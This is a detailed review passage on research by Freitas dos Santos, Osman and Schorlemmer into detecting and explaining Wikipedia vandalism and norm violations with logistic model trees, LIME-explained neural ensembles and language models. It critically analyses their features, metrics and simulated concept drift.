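# Thiago Freitas dos Santos, Nardine Osman and Marco Schorlemmer on detecting norm violations with interpretable machine learning

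## The task, the Wikipedia data and the features that describe an edit

Online communities have norms, such as writing in the house style, staying out of edit wars and not vandalising articles. Norm violation detection is the task of deciding, from a record of a member's action, whether the community regards that action as breaking one of its norms. It belongs to research on normative systems, which use norms to specify and regulate how people or software agents behave. The wording of a norm does not fully determine what counts as a violation, because members with different backgrounds read the same rule differently and a community may come to accept a word that it once banned.

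Thiago Freitas dos Santos worked on this problem as a doctoral student at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA-CSIC) in Bellaterra, near Barcelona, advised by Nardine Osman and Marco Schorlemmer. They ask whether a system can learn from labelled examples how a community interprets a norm, and then show a person who broke the norm which parts of their action contributed to its being classified as a violation.

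Their first paper on the subject, *Learning for Detecting Norm Violation in Online Communities* (2021), appeared at COINE, a workshop on norms and organisations in multi-agent systems, and uses a single readable tree model. At the AAMAS conference a year later, Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer (2022), in *Ensemble and Incremental Learning for Norm Violation Detection*, turned to groups of neural networks that keep learning as the community's view shifts. Language models came in 2023, with an article in the journal *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* and an IJCAI conference paper, *Cross-community Adapter Learning (CAL) to Understand the Evolving Meanings of Norm Violation* (2023), which uses data from established communities to help a new one. Three more works date from early 2024: an article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, *Is this a violation?* (2024); the doctoral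 thesis, Freitas dos Santos (2024), *A Multi-Scenario Approach to Continuously Learn and Understand the Evolution of Norm Violations*; and a user study, Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer (2024), *Can Interpretability Layouts Influence Human Perception of Offensive Sentences?*

### The assumption that violators misunderstand

In their 2021 paper, Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer assume that many violations are misunderstandings, in which the member did not know or did not share the community's interpretation of the rule. If so, an explanation is more useful than a rejection alone, because it tells a well-meaning person what to change.

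Vandalism is an awkward test of this assumption, because someone who defaces an article on purpose already knows what was wrong with the edit. A list of the features that led to its detection might even help them with the next attempt. PAN's *Wikipedia Vandalism Detection 2010*, the page of a competition for vandalism detectors, defines vandalism as a change made "in a deliberate attempt to compromise the integrity of Wikipedia". Webis' *Wikipedia Vandalism*, the project page of a research group at Bauhaus-Universität Weimar, likewise lists vandalism among the deliberate misuses of social software. It puts edit wars in a separate category, where well-intentioned actions add up to harm. Edit warring or breaches of the style rules would have suited the assumption better.

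Explanations are still useful, because any detector will flag some honest edits, and the people who made them need to know why. Freitas dos Santos also gives reasons that don't depend on the violator's state of mind. Explanations let engineers see when a model relies on the wrong things, let members correct it, and let researchers follow how a community's view of bad behaviour changes.

### From a new edit to a decision

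The thesis lays out the proposed system as a loop:

1. The system trains a model on actions that people have labelled as violations or as regular behaviour. After the first round of training the model is ready for use.
2. The system watches every new action in the community. On Wikipedia, an action is an attempt to edit an article.
3. It converts the action into a set of features, each one a measured property of the edit, or it takes the text directly. Text may need some cleaning first, such as correcting misspelt words or removing stray symbols.
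4. If the model flags the action, the system blocks it, informs the member and names the features or words that counted against it. If the model does not flag it, the system publishes the action.
5. In both cases members can say that the model got it wrong. The system treats their feedback as the correct answer and uses it in the next round of training.

Any reader can report vandalism that the system misses, because it appears on the page. When the system blocks a good edit, the rest of the community never sees it, so correcting the mistake depends largely on the editor objecting, and a newcomer may simply leave instead. This makes the reasons given in step 4 very important. Freitas dos Santos simulates the feedback in his experiments and leaves for future work a procedure in which members would argue over disputed cases and agree on the feedback together.

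On Wikipedia, edit filters written by volunteers can stop an edit before it is saved. After publication, programs such as ClueBot NG, a machine-learning bot on the English edition, revert suspected vandalism, and human patrollers deal with much of the rest.

### Where the edits and their labels come from

The dataset contains 32,439 edits, of which 2,394 (a little over 7%) are vandalism and 30,045 are regular. At least three workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, judged each edit.

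The data appears to come from the *PAN Wikipedia Vandalism Corpus 2010 (PAN-WVC-10)* (2010), which researchers at Bauhaus-Universität Weimar compiled, although Freitas dos Santos writes that Wikipedia provides it. The labelling procedure in the corpus documentation matches the one in the thesis, and the counts are nearly the same. The corpus record lists 32,452 edits to 28,468 articles, with 2,391 cases of vandalism. That is 13 more edits and three fewer cases of vandalism than in the thesis, a difference too small to affect any result.

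The Weimar researchers built the corpus for the 2010 competition. Potthast, Stein and Holfeld (2010) explain in *Overview of the 1st International Competition on Wikipedia Vandalism Detection* that the two earlier collections did not reflect how rare vandalism is, and that nobody had double-checked their labels with different annotators. The new corpus draws its edits from one week of Wikipedia's logs, which keeps vandalism at roughly its natural frequency. In *Crowdsourcing a Wikipedia Vandalism Corpus*, Martin Potthast reports that 753 annotators cast 193,022 votes, an average of nearly six per edit. The level of agreement among the annotators decided each label.

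The authors want a system that learns what a community's members count as a violation, but these labels come from 753 paid Mechanical Turk workers who were not selected for being members of Wikipedia. A model that reproduces the labels has learned how those workers read the norm. Their reading probably differs little from the community's on blatant vandalism, but it could differ more on borderline edits, where the community's own reading counts most. The edits also come from a single week and don't show the community's view of the norm changing, so the authors had to create such changes artificially. For the later work on text, Freitas dos Santos added his own labels for six kinds of hate speech.

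### What the features measure

Potthast and colleagues define the task formally. An edit *e* is the step from one revision of an article to the next. A function α converts the edit into a list of numbers, called features. A classifier *c* converts this list into a score between 0 and 1, and the system flags the edit if *c*(α(*e*)) exceeds a chosen threshold τ. The classifier and any explanation built on the features can use only the information that α records. If no feature records that an edit inserted a false date, such an explanation cannot identify the false date as the problem.

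Most of the features come from West and Lee's *Multilingual Vandalism Detection using Language-Independent & Ex Post Facto Evidence* (2011), which defines 65 features for English, German and Spanish edits. Their detector won the 2011 PAN competition. Many of the features are simple counts. To measure offensive language in English, their program checks an edit against a list of more than 1,300 words. It adds one for each match the edit inserts and subtracts one for each match it removes, so an edit that only removes offensive words gets a negative number. Another feature divides this count by the change in the article's size.

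Freitas dos Santos adds three features from his dataset, one for wiki markup and two for English profanity. The 2021 paper reports 61 features and the thesis 57, so their feature rankings may not be directly comparable. The authors sorted the features by hand into four groups.

| Group | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User's direct actions | The text of the edit, the comment left with it, the article's state afterwards, and the time | Share of the added text that is alphabetic |
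| User's profile | The editor's history on Wikipedia | Number of edits relative to the time since the editor's first one |
| Page's history | The article's past | Time since the page's creation |
| Reversions | Whether the article went back to an earlier version, and related measures | Whether someone undid the edit |

Some features in the last group become known only after an edit is live, which is a problem for a system meant to block edits before they go live.

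The groups also differ in whether an editor can act on them. An editor who learns that their text is mostly symbols can rewrite it, but rewriting won't change how few edits they have made. West and Lee ranked the English features by information gain, roughly how much each one helps tell vandalism from regular edits. The top three were scores from WikiTrust, a system that rates text by how well it survives later editing and by the reputation of the editors who keep it. Below these came signs that someone had reverted the edit, then measures of how much the editor had contributed before. A reputation score for the editor's country of origin ranked ninth. The length of the editor's comment and the amount of offensive language, adjusted for the size of the edit, are both things an editor could change, and they ranked 16th and 17th.

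A model can therefore be accurate while relying mostly on who the editor is and what other people did after the edit. A faithful explanation of such a model would often give the violator little to act on, and where the country score decided the result, it would give them a reason that many communities would not accept. The 2021 paper promises information about the features *of the action* that make it a violation, but only the first group in the taxonomy clearly fits that description.

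### Measuring success when violations are rare

All of this work uses two measures, recall and precision. Recall is the share of a class that the model labels correctly. For vandalism it equals TP / (TP + FN), where TP is the number of vandalism edits that the model flags and FN is the number that it misses. Precision is the share of flagged edits that are vandalism, TP / (TP + FP), where FP is the number of regular edits that the model flags. In an example from Potthast and colleagues, a detector examines 20 edits, ten of them vandalism. It flags eight of the vandalism edits and three of the regular ones, so its recall is 80% and its precision is 8/11, or about 73%.

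Just over 7% of the edits in the corpus are vandalism, and this class imbalance causes problems in both training and evaluation. During training, a model sees so many regular edits that it can do well by favouring them. In evaluation, plain accuracy is nearly useless, because a model that called every edit regular would be right almost 93% of the time and catch no vandalism.

The second difficulty is interpreting a good result. A detector that labelled 90% of each class correctly would catch about 2,150 of the 2,394 vandalism edits in this corpus, but it would also flag about 3,000 of the 30,045 regular ones. Its precision would be roughly 42%, and more than half of the people it blocked would have done nothing wrong. Recall figures, even for both classes, do not show this unless the reader combines them with the class sizes. Potthast and colleagues concluded after their competition that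 precision may be the more important measure for vandalism, and questioned their own decision to rank the entrants by a different one. The thesis evaluates its models by recall and two summary measures, one of which, the area under the precision-recall curve, does take precision into account. Precision deserves at least as much attention as recall in a system that blocks edits before anyone else sees them.

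### Two ways of giving reasons

The systems also differ in where their explanations come from. An interpretable model is one whose structure shows how it reached an output. A small decision tree is the usual example, because a reader can follow its branches from the first test to the output. West and Lee had already chosen a type of decision tree partly because people can read it. The 2021 system by Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer uses a logistic model tree, which has a logistic regression equation at each leaf.

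Neural networks have no such path to follow, so Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer use post-hoc attribution, in which a separate method, applied after training, scores each input for its influence on the output. They use LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex model's outputs around one case, and integrated gradients, which adds up a network's gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. Freitas dos Santos discusses both as interpretability, but they give a weaker guarantee than a readable tree, whose branches are the computation itself, because an attribution score is an estimate about a hidden computation and can be wrong.

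Even a perfectly faithful explanation may cite a feature that only tends to accompany vandalism, because it reports whatever the model used. Comment length is one of the features, for example, so an editor could be told that their edit was flagged partly because of a short comment, even though leaving one breaks no rule against vandalism.

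## A logistic model tree that classifies edits and gives its reasons

The 2021 system uses a single logistic model tree both to classify an edit and to explain the decision. Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer preferred it to a neural network because they wanted to tell editors what had counted against them. The tree gives each feature a weight in an equation that anyone can inspect, whereas a neural network's individual weights would mean nothing to an editor.

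### How an edit reaches a probability

Landwehr, Hall and Frank (2004), in *Logistic Model Trees*, combined two older methods, decision trees and logistic regression, into the logistic model tree. A decision tree sorts cases with a series of tests and gives every case in the same leaf the same label. Logistic regression adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability, but it applies the same weights to every case. A logistic model tree sorts the cases first and uses a separate regression equation at each leaf, so a feature can count for more in some kinds of edit than in others.

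The tree for Wikipedia edits has four decision nodes and five leaves. Each decision node compares one feature of the edit with a threshold. The edit goes down one branch if its value is below the threshold and down the other if it is not, and after at most four such tests it arrives at a leaf. The equation there is:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Here *p* is the probability that the edit is vandalism, each *x* is the value of a feature, and the *b* in front of it is the weight the model learned for that feature. The first term, *b*₀, is the same for every edit at that leaf. The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds (a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4). If the right-hand side adds up to *z*, then *p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). A *z* of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 2 gives 88%, and −2 gives 12%.

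The training algorithm of Landwehr and colleagues builds these equations one feature at a time. Starting with all the training edits, it finds the feature that best reduces the remaining error, adjusts the equation for that feature, and repeats. It stops when further steps no longer help on edits held back for testing, which tends to leave irrelevant features out. It then splits the edits into branches and continues adjusting the equation in each branch using only the edits there, so each leaf adapts weights first learned from all the edits. Finally, it prunes branches that add complexity without enough gain in accuracy.

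On 36 standard datasets, logistic model trees were competitive with boosted decision trees, which combine the votes of many trees and are much harder to read. But five equations that can draw on 61 features are still too much to show an editor, so the system has to choose which parts to show.

### How the system picks its reasons

The system multiplies each feature's value by its weight at the leaf. It keeps only the positive products, which make it more likely to classify the edit as vandalism. It then uses K-means, a standard clustering method, to split these products into a high group and a low group. K-means starts with two centres, assigns each product to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The system gives the features in the high group as its reasons and shows the editor the matching part of the taxonomy.

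K-means lets the number of reasons vary from edit to edit, unlike a fixed "top three". But it makes two groups even when the products are nearly equal, so a tiny difference can determine whether the editor is told about a feature. The selection does not use the threshold tests that sent the edit to its leaf, although those tests determined which weights applied.

The 2021 paper works through a real case in which someone added "i like man!!" to an article on asteroids. The system gives three reasons. The paper prints the feature values and the products of those values and their weights, so dividing each product by its feature value gives the weight.

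| Feature | What it measures | Value | Weight | Product | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WT_NO_DELAY | WikiTrust score at the time of the edit | 0.731 | 1.48 | 1.083 | × 3.0 |
| HIST_REP_COUNTRY | Record of editors from the same country | 0.155 | 5.8 | 0.900 | × 2.5 |
| LANG_ALL_ALPHA | Share of the added text that is alphabetic | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.726 | × 2.1 |

The last column follows from the equation, because adding a product to the logarithm of the odds multiplies the odds by e raised to that product. The WikiTrust score therefore makes the odds of vandalism about three times what they would be if the score were zero. The three features together multiply the odds by about 15.

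This is not enough to calculate the probability that the model gave the edit, because the paper doesn't report *b*₀ or the remaining products, some of which may be negative. If the rest of the equation gave odds of 1 to 5, the three features would raise them to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If it gave odds of 1 to 50, the probability would be only about 23%.

The multipliers also depend on the form of the equation in the authors' software. For two classes, Landwehr and colleagues use two functions with opposite signs, so the log-odds of a class are twice the value of its function. If the printed products come from that form, each multiplier should be squared, but the order of the reasons would stay the same.

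### How well it detects vandalism

Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer tested the tree with ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the edits into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. Accuracy was 96%. For vandalism, precision was 78.1% and recall was 63.8%.

The tree therefore caught about 1,527 of the corpus's 2,394 cases of vandalism and missed about 867. It also flagged about 430 of the 30,045 regular edits. Its accuracy looks less impressive given that labeling every edit regular would be 92.6% accurate, but the tree makes about 1,300 mistakes instead of 2,394.

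The best part of the result, for a system that blocks edits, is that it would wrongly block only about 1.4% of regular edits. Still, more than one in five of the edits it blocked would be regular ones, and it would miss over a third of the vandalism. Dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer name the imbalanced data as a limitation, and it probably accounts for much of the missed vandalism. The scores may also be slightly too high, because some of the features exist only after an edit is live.

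Other researchers did better on the same corpus with a less readable model. In *Wikipedia Vandalism Detection* (2011), Adler, de Alfaro and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and reported 75% precision at 80% recall. That would mean catching almost 400 more cases of vandalism than the logistic model tree, with about 200 more false alarms. They used different features, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer gave up for a readable model.

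The same random forest could also run at 99% precision, where it caught 30% of the vandalism. On this corpus that is about 718 cases, with about seven false alarms. A logistic model tree also outputs a probability, so a community could raise the threshold for blocking and leave the doubtful edits to human patrollers. The 2021 results don't show how much vandalism the tree would catch at a higher threshold.

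### Whether an editor can act on the reasons

Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer want the reasons to help people correct their edits. Anyone who knows Wikipedia could tell the editor of the asteroid article that the text is a personal remark and has nothing to do with asteroids. None of the three reasons is close to that explanation.

The WikiTrust score is the largest of them. In *Detecting Wikipedia Vandalism using WikiTrust*, Adler, de Alfaro and Pye (2010) describe a version they built that uses only information available at the time of the edit. It gives every word in an article a reputation from 0 to 9. New words from a newcomer or an anonymous editor start at 0, regardless of their content. In the small decision tree they print, the strongest sign of vandalism is a rise in the number of words with reputation 0, and one extra word is enough to trigger it. If the editor had added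 a correct sentence about asteroids instead, the result of that test would have been the same. A smaller edit or a longer comment would improve the score a little.

The WikiTrust score also limits how readable the tree is, because the score is the output of another classifier, which uses about 70 pieces of data according to West and Lee. An editor can learn from the tree that the score counted against them, but not which of those pieces was responsible.

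The second reason, the country score, has less to do with the edit itself. It estimates how likely an editor from a given place is to be a vandal. According to Adler and colleagues (2011), the software locates an anonymous editor by IP address and combines the past behaviour of editors from the same region. The score has a large weight in the example. If the same text had come from a country with a score of 0.05 instead of 0.155, and the edit had still reached the same leaf, the odds of vandalism would have been a little over half as high. The editor could probably avoid this score by registering an account, since the score is meant for anonymous edits. Registering would also improve the WikiTrust score, without any change to the text.

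Only the alphabetic share describes what the editor wrote, and it is misleading as advice. Its weight is positive, so a higher share of letters makes an edit more likely to be classified as vandalism. The value of 0.615 is 8/13, which fits the eight letters in "i like man!!" if the edit contained 13 characters, one more than the printed text. Deleting the two exclamation marks would raise the share to 8/11 and the odds of vandalism by about 14%, if nothing else changed. Ordinary English prose is about four-fifths letters, so on this feature a well-written sentence would look even more like vandalism. The editor could lower the share by adding digits or symbols. The weight may be positive because good edits often contain dates, links and references, but an editor could hardly guess that from the reason given.

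Part of the trouble is how the system calculates influence. Each product measures the difference between a feature's actual value and zero, and an edit with an alphabetic share of zero would contain no letters. Nearly every edit that adds prose will therefore have a sizeable positive product for this feature at that leaf, whether or not it is vandalism. West and Lee ranked the alphabetic share only 32nd of 58 features by how well it separates the two classes in English. Features that count in an editor's favour have the opposite problem. If a long editing history lowers the odds of vandalism, a newcomer with no history gets a product of zero, and the system will not name the missing history even if it made the difference. Comparing each value with the average for regular edits would ease both problems.

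Existing methods could have given better reasons. West and Lee also defined a count of first-person pronouns, which would pick up the "i" in this edit and be easy for an editor to understand. Adler and colleagues' 2011 review describes work that tested whether new text belongs in an article by checking how well it compresses together with the existing text. This test comes closer to the real objection to the edit, but it tends to flag any large addition and overlook short insults.

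A community could also remove the features it does not want to give as reasons. When Adler and colleagues left all the reputation features out of their 2011 random forest, including the country score and WikiTrust's word reputations, the area under its precision-recall curve fell from 0.82 to 0.76 for detection at the time of the edit. Many communities might accept that loss. The remaining features included some facts about the editor, such as whether they had registered.

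Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer acknowledge that a feature's influence is specific to the model they trained. Another model could reach the same decision about the asteroid edit for different reasons. West and Lee found signs of this in their own tree for English. The feature for wiki markup ranked 25th when they assessed features one at a time, but third when they chose the best set of five. They concluded that many features overlap. When two features carry much the same information, a model can put most of the weight on either. The reasons therefore describe how this tree classifies edits, and are weak evidence of what Wikipedia's members object to.

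The explanation works much better for engineers and moderators. It shows them that the system counts an editor's country against the editor, which a bare "vandalism" label would have hidden, and they can then remove the feature or overrule the decision. The 2021 system cannot learn from such objections because it has no way to be retrained, a problem that Freitas dos Santos and colleagues worked on the following year. Even with retraining, a corrected label would only mark the edit as acceptable, without indicating that the model should stop using the country score.

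The authors also had no measure of whether the system improves interactions in a community. Cross-validation tests only the labels. To test the explanations, researchers would need to block real edits with and without giving the editors reasons, and compare how often the editors come back with a version that the community keeps.

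## Neural network ensembles that follow changing norms, explained with LIME

The logistic model tree in *Learning for Detecting Norm Violation in Online Communities* cannot adapt when a community's view changes, and it missed more than a third of the vandalism. In 2022 Freitas dos Santos and colleagues tried to solve both problems by replacing the tree with a group of small neural networks, which can keep learning from new edits and train on balanced samples.

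People can't interpret the new model by reading it, as they could with the tree. The 2022 paper leaves explanations for future work. In his thesis, Freitas dos Santos names the system FeDAL (Feedback-Driven Adaptive Learning) and uses LIME to explain its decisions.

### Up to twelve networks and a vote

An ensemble combines the votes of several models into one output. Each network in FeDAL passes the 57 features of an edit through two hidden layers, one with six nodes and one with three, and has fewer than 400 adjustable weights.

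Each network trains on all the available vandalism and an equal number of regular edits, with different regular edits for each network. A typical block of 512 edits from this corpus contains about 38 cases of vandalism and 474 regular edits, enough to give 12 networks 38 regular edits each. Half of each network's training data is vandalism, so favouring regular edits doesn't improve its training accuracy, and the 12 together still use almost all the data. The networks classify each new edit by majority vote.

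Freitas dos Santos limits the ensemble to 12 networks to save computing power. If vandalism becomes rarer, the system copies existing vandalism edits until 12 equal samples cover the regular ones. He also tried SMOTE, which creates artificial examples by blending real ones. The two methods did about equally well before the community's view changed. Afterwards, copying gave better recall for vandalism and SMOTE for regular edits.

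### Training on everything, on blocks or on single edits

The thesis compares three ways of keeping the ensemble up to date.

Batch training starts from scratch each time, using every edit collected so far. The old edits still carry the old labels, so the system gives new edits 100 times as much weight. The community has to store all its data, and each round of training takes longer than the last.

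Mini-batch training collects 512 new edits, updates the existing networks on them and then discards the edits. Each update takes about the same time, however long the system has been running.

Online training updates the networks after every edit. One edit cannot form a balanced sample, so the algorithm compensates by varying how many networks it trains. It trains all of them on a case of vandalism. If members have reclassified an edit as regular, it trains half the networks plus one, which is just enough to win a vote. It trains only one network on any other regular edit, and the networks take turns.

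### A simulated change of view

Concept drift is a change over time in the data a model must learn, which here means a change in what the community counts as a violation. The corpus contains no such change and no feedback from real members, so Freitas dos Santos simulated both.

He first trained the ensembles on about half of the training data, with its original labels. He then used K-means to sort the 1,078 vandalism edits in the other half into four groups by their features, and relabelled the largest group, 555 edits, as regular. This simulated a community that suddenly began to accept just over half of what it used to call vandalism. The mini-batch and online ensembles then learned from the second half alone, while the batch method trained new networks on both halves. The results below are averages over three runs of ten-fold cross-validation. The last column gives the share of relabelled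 edits that the ensemble correctly treated as regular.

| Training | Vandalism recall, before | Vandalism recall, after | Regular recall, before | Regular recall, after | Recall on relabelled edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 0.891 | 0.854 | 0.898 | 0.874 | 0.869 |
| Mini-batch | 0.887 | 0.854 | 0.914 | 0.846 | 0.854 |
| Online | 0.904 | 0.807 | 0.889 | 0.861 | 0.921 |

With all three methods, recall on the relabelled edits started near zero, as expected for models trained on the old labels, and rose as new data came in. Online training did best on these edits but lost the most recall on the remaining vandalism. Freitas dos Santos attributes this to a bias towards the regular class. An ensemble that classifies more edits as regular will get more of the relabelled ones right, whether or not it has learned what distinguishes them.

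Online training's small lead before the drift also depends on the details of the algorithm. In 2022, Freitas dos Santos and colleagues used an earlier version that trained every network on every edit. With that version, mini-batch training was ahead before the drift, with a vandalism recall of 0.908 against 0.862 for online training. After the drift, mini-batch training had the better vandalism recall in both studies.

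To find out whether the ensemble was worth the extra computing, Freitas dos Santos compared it with a single network. With mini-batch training, the single network detected vandalism about as well as the ensemble before the drift. After the drift, it learned the new labels but lost some of what it had learned earlier, and the ensemble was significantly better on both vandalism and regular edits. With online training, the single network was worse at detecting vandalism throughout. With batch training, it failed badly on regular edits in several runs. The case for an ensemble is therefore strongest when the data changes or arrives one edit at a time.

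In these tests, every new edit had a label that matched the new view. Real members would comment on only some edits and would often disagree. Freitas dos Santos acknowledges that his simulated feedback is consistent, and he plans a test in which only part of a group changes its label.

### The cost in false alarms

The thesis does not report precision for these tests, but it can be calculated from the recalls and test set sizes. Before the drift, each test set had 239 cases of vandalism and 3,005 regular edits. The mini-batch ensemble would catch about 212 cases (0.887 × 239) and wrongly flag about 258 regular edits (0.086 × 3,005), giving a precision of about 45% (212 / 470). After the drift, each test set had 117 cases of vandalism and 3,127 regular edits, so the ensemble would catch about 100 cases and wrongly flag about 482 edits. Precision would drop to about 17%, meaning that about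 five in six flagged edits would be acceptable to the community.

Part of this drop comes from vandalism becoming rarer, which would have lowered precision to about 28% even if both recalls had stayed at their earlier levels. The rest comes from new mistakes on regular edits, mostly ones whose labels had not changed. Each test set contained about 122 relabelled edits, and the ensemble would wrongly flag only about 18 of them. The other 464 or so false alarms are on edits that had always counted as regular, up from 258 before the drift.

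The ensemble has better recall than the tree but much lower precision, which was 78% for the tree. Balanced training probably explains much of the drop, because each network learns as if half of all edits were vandalism. A community could require ten votes out of 12 before blocking an edit, which should reduce the false alarms, but the thesis includes no test of how much vandalism would then get through.

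Freitas dos Santos argues that blocking offensive actions may matter more to an online community than avoiding mistakes on regular behaviour. This priority is reasonable for a forum where members face abuse, but it suits Wikipedia less well. Javanmardi, McDonald and Lopes, in *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2011), cite an earlier study in which 28% of vandalism was offensive and 53% was nonsense. Anyone can undo nonsense once it appears. Adler and colleagues also say that Wikipedia's community has little tolerance for tools that flag legitimate edits as vandalism, which is why its early bots rarely did so and missed most of the vandalism.

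The thesis also reports the area under the ROC curve (AUC-ROC), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen case of vandalism a higher score than a randomly chosen regular edit. It doesn't depend on how rare vandalism is, so it can be high even when precision is poor. Before the drift, the three ensembles had an AUC-ROC between 0.951 and 0.958.

Javanmardi and colleagues had already reached 0.9553 in 2011 with a random forest of 1,000 decision trees. They tested it on the PAN competition's separate test set and warn that cross-validated results on the merged data are not comparable with results on that set. When they cross-validated their model on the competition's training edits, it scored 0.974. That is probably the closer comparison with FeDAL, although the data splits still differ, and it favours the older model.

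The best of the three ensembles scored 0.735 on the area under the precision-recall curve, which does reflect the rarity of vandalism. Adler and colleagues reached 0.82 on the same corpus using only information available at the time of the edit, though they had about twice as much training data. FeDAL doesn't detect vandalism better than the systems of 2011, so its contribution is its ability to update.

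### How LIME scores an edit

LIME needs only a model's outputs, so it can explain 12 voting networks as easily as one. Freitas dos Santos applies it to one vandalism edit at a time:

1. LIME generates 1,024 variations of the edit by changing its feature values at random, following the distribution of values in the data.
2. It runs the ensemble on each variation and records the output.
3. It gives more weight to variations that are closer to the original edit.
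4. It fits a simple model, such as a weighted sum of the features, to these outputs. Each feature's weight in the simple model is its relevance score. A positive score means that the feature pushed the ensemble towards vandalism, and a negative score means that it pushed towards regular.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

*L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

Here *f* is the ensemble and π measures how close a variation is to the original edit. *L* measures how badly *g* reproduces the ensemble's outputs near that edit, and Ω measures how complicated *g* is. A good explanation is therefore accurate around one edit and short enough for a person to follow, though it may be quite wrong about other edits.

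LIME also divides each continuous feature into ranges. In one example from the thesis, the share of added text that is alphabetic has four ranges: up to 0.68, 0.68 to 0.72, 0.72 to 0.8, and above 0.8. The asteroid edit that the tree classified had a share of 0.615, so it would fall in the lowest range. The feature's score would show the effect of being in that range rather than another.

This avoids a fault in the tree's explanations, which compared every value with zero and so could never give the absence of something as a reason. With LIME, a very short editing history can count as a reason. However, the same edit can fall into different ranges under different training methods, because LIME calculates the ranges from the whole dataset for batch training and from the latest 512 edits for the other two methods.

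To find which features matter most overall, Freitas dos Santos sums each one's scores across all the vandalism edits in the test set and ranks them by total.

### Which features matter, and how far the totals can show a change

The features NEXT_COMMENT_VAND and HASH_REVERTED lose much of their relevance after the drift. According to the thesis, the first shows whether the comment following an edit concerns vandalism, and the second shows whether someone reverted the article's content. With batch training, a NEXT_COMMENT_VAND value of 1 strongly indicated vandalism before the drift but counted against it afterwards.

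The size of these changes is hard to interpret because the totals cover 239 edits before the drift and 117 after it. The formula in the thesis is a plain sum, and Freitas dos Santos describes no adjustment for the number of edits. A feature with the same influence on every edit would therefore lose about half its total.

The problem is worse for these two features. NEXT_COMMENT_VAND was 1 in 59% of vandalism edits before the drift and in 18.8% after it. If the test sets had the same proportions, the number of edits contributing to the total would fall from about 141 to 22. The total would then drop by about 84% even if the ensemble had learned nothing new. The same calculation for HASH_REVERTED, which went from 66.5% to about 35%, gives a drop of about 74%. The change of sign for NEXT_COMMENT_VAND is much better evidence, because a change in the number of edits alone cannot turn a positive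 total into a negative one. Average scores per edit would have made the other comparisons meaningful too.

Comparisons between training methods at the same stage don't have this problem, since they cover the same number of edits. Before the drift, the three methods had similar recall for vandalism, but their feature rankings differed. An editor could therefore get different reasons for the same decision depending on how the engineers trained the networks. Freitas dos Santos recommends trying other explanation methods to find a more consistent set of features.

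Online training gave most features totals of about 5, compared with roughly 15 to 20 for the leading features under the other methods. He takes this to mean that many features matter about equally, so an editor would have to change a lot to get an edit accepted. The totals could also be lower because the online ensemble, as he notes, gives lower probabilities of vandalism on average, and smaller outputs tend to produce smaller scores.

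HIST_REP_COUNTRY, the country score, is one of the strongest features under online training and also ranks high under mini-batch training. The neural networks therefore still use the most objectionable reason in the earlier tree-based system, and removing it might lower their performance. When Freitas dos Santos examined why SMOTE had done worse than copying, he linked 73% of the errors behind its lower performance to the reduced relevance of this feature.

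### Features that exist only after the edit

NEXT_COMMENT_VAND and HASH_REVERTED appear to record how other people reacted to an edit. People who undo vandalism often say so in their comments, so these features come close to giving the model another person's judgment of the edit. West and Lee found such evidence to be an overwhelmingly strong sign of vandalism, but they explain that it is available only if a detector can delay its decision. Adler and colleagues treat detection at the time of the edit as a separate task and exclude all later information from it.

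When FeDAL decides whether to block an edit, nobody has reverted or commented on it yet, so both features would have to be 0 or missing for every edit. Before the drift, the ensemble had learned to associate a NEXT_COMMENT_VAND value of 0 with regular edits, so it would probably miss much of the vandalism it caught in the tests. The reported recalls better describe a system that reviews edits some time after publication. To find out how well FeDAL would work as a filter, researchers would have to remove these features and retrain it.

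The same features undermine the drift experiment. According to Freitas dos Santos, 96.7% of the relabelled edits had HASH_REVERTED equal to 1. His figures also imply that about 97.5% of them had NEXT_COMMENT_VAND equal to 1, far more than among the edits that kept their vandalism label. K-means seems to have grouped the edits largely by how other editors had reacted to them. The simulated community therefore began to accept edits that real editors had undone and complained about, and kept rejecting many that had drawn no such reaction.

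When members of a real community stop objecting to a kind of edit, they also stop reverting it. The simulation changed the labels but left the reactions as they were, so the ensemble could adapt largely by learning that a revert and a complaint now point to an acceptable edit, without needing to learn anything about the text. The recalls of 0.85 to 0.92 on relabelled edits show that the networks can reverse a pattern they learned earlier, but they are weak evidence that FeDAL could follow a real community. A more realistic simulation would remove the reaction features and relabel edits with similar content, such as those that use a word the community has come to accept.

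## Word-level explanations from language models and their effect on readers

FeDAL works from 57 measurements of an edit, which capture little of what its words mean. For his next system, LaMAL (Language Model Adaptive Learning), Freitas dos Santos gave the text itself to two language models from 2019, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. Their developers had already trained them on large collections of general text, so they need fewer labelled edits than an untrained network would. They have about 66 million and 125 million adjustable weights, tiny by 2026 standards. Because its input is text, LaMAL can explain a decision by highlighting words instead of naming features such as the editor's country.

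### Detecting hate speech and sorting it into classes

The Mechanical Turk workers had labelled each edit only as vandalism or regular. Freitas dos Santos picked out 639 vandalism edits that contain hate speech and put each into one or more of six classes. He did this alone, so we can't tell how often another reader would have chosen differently. He describes his labels as one of many possible community views. He also corrected misspelt insults by hand.

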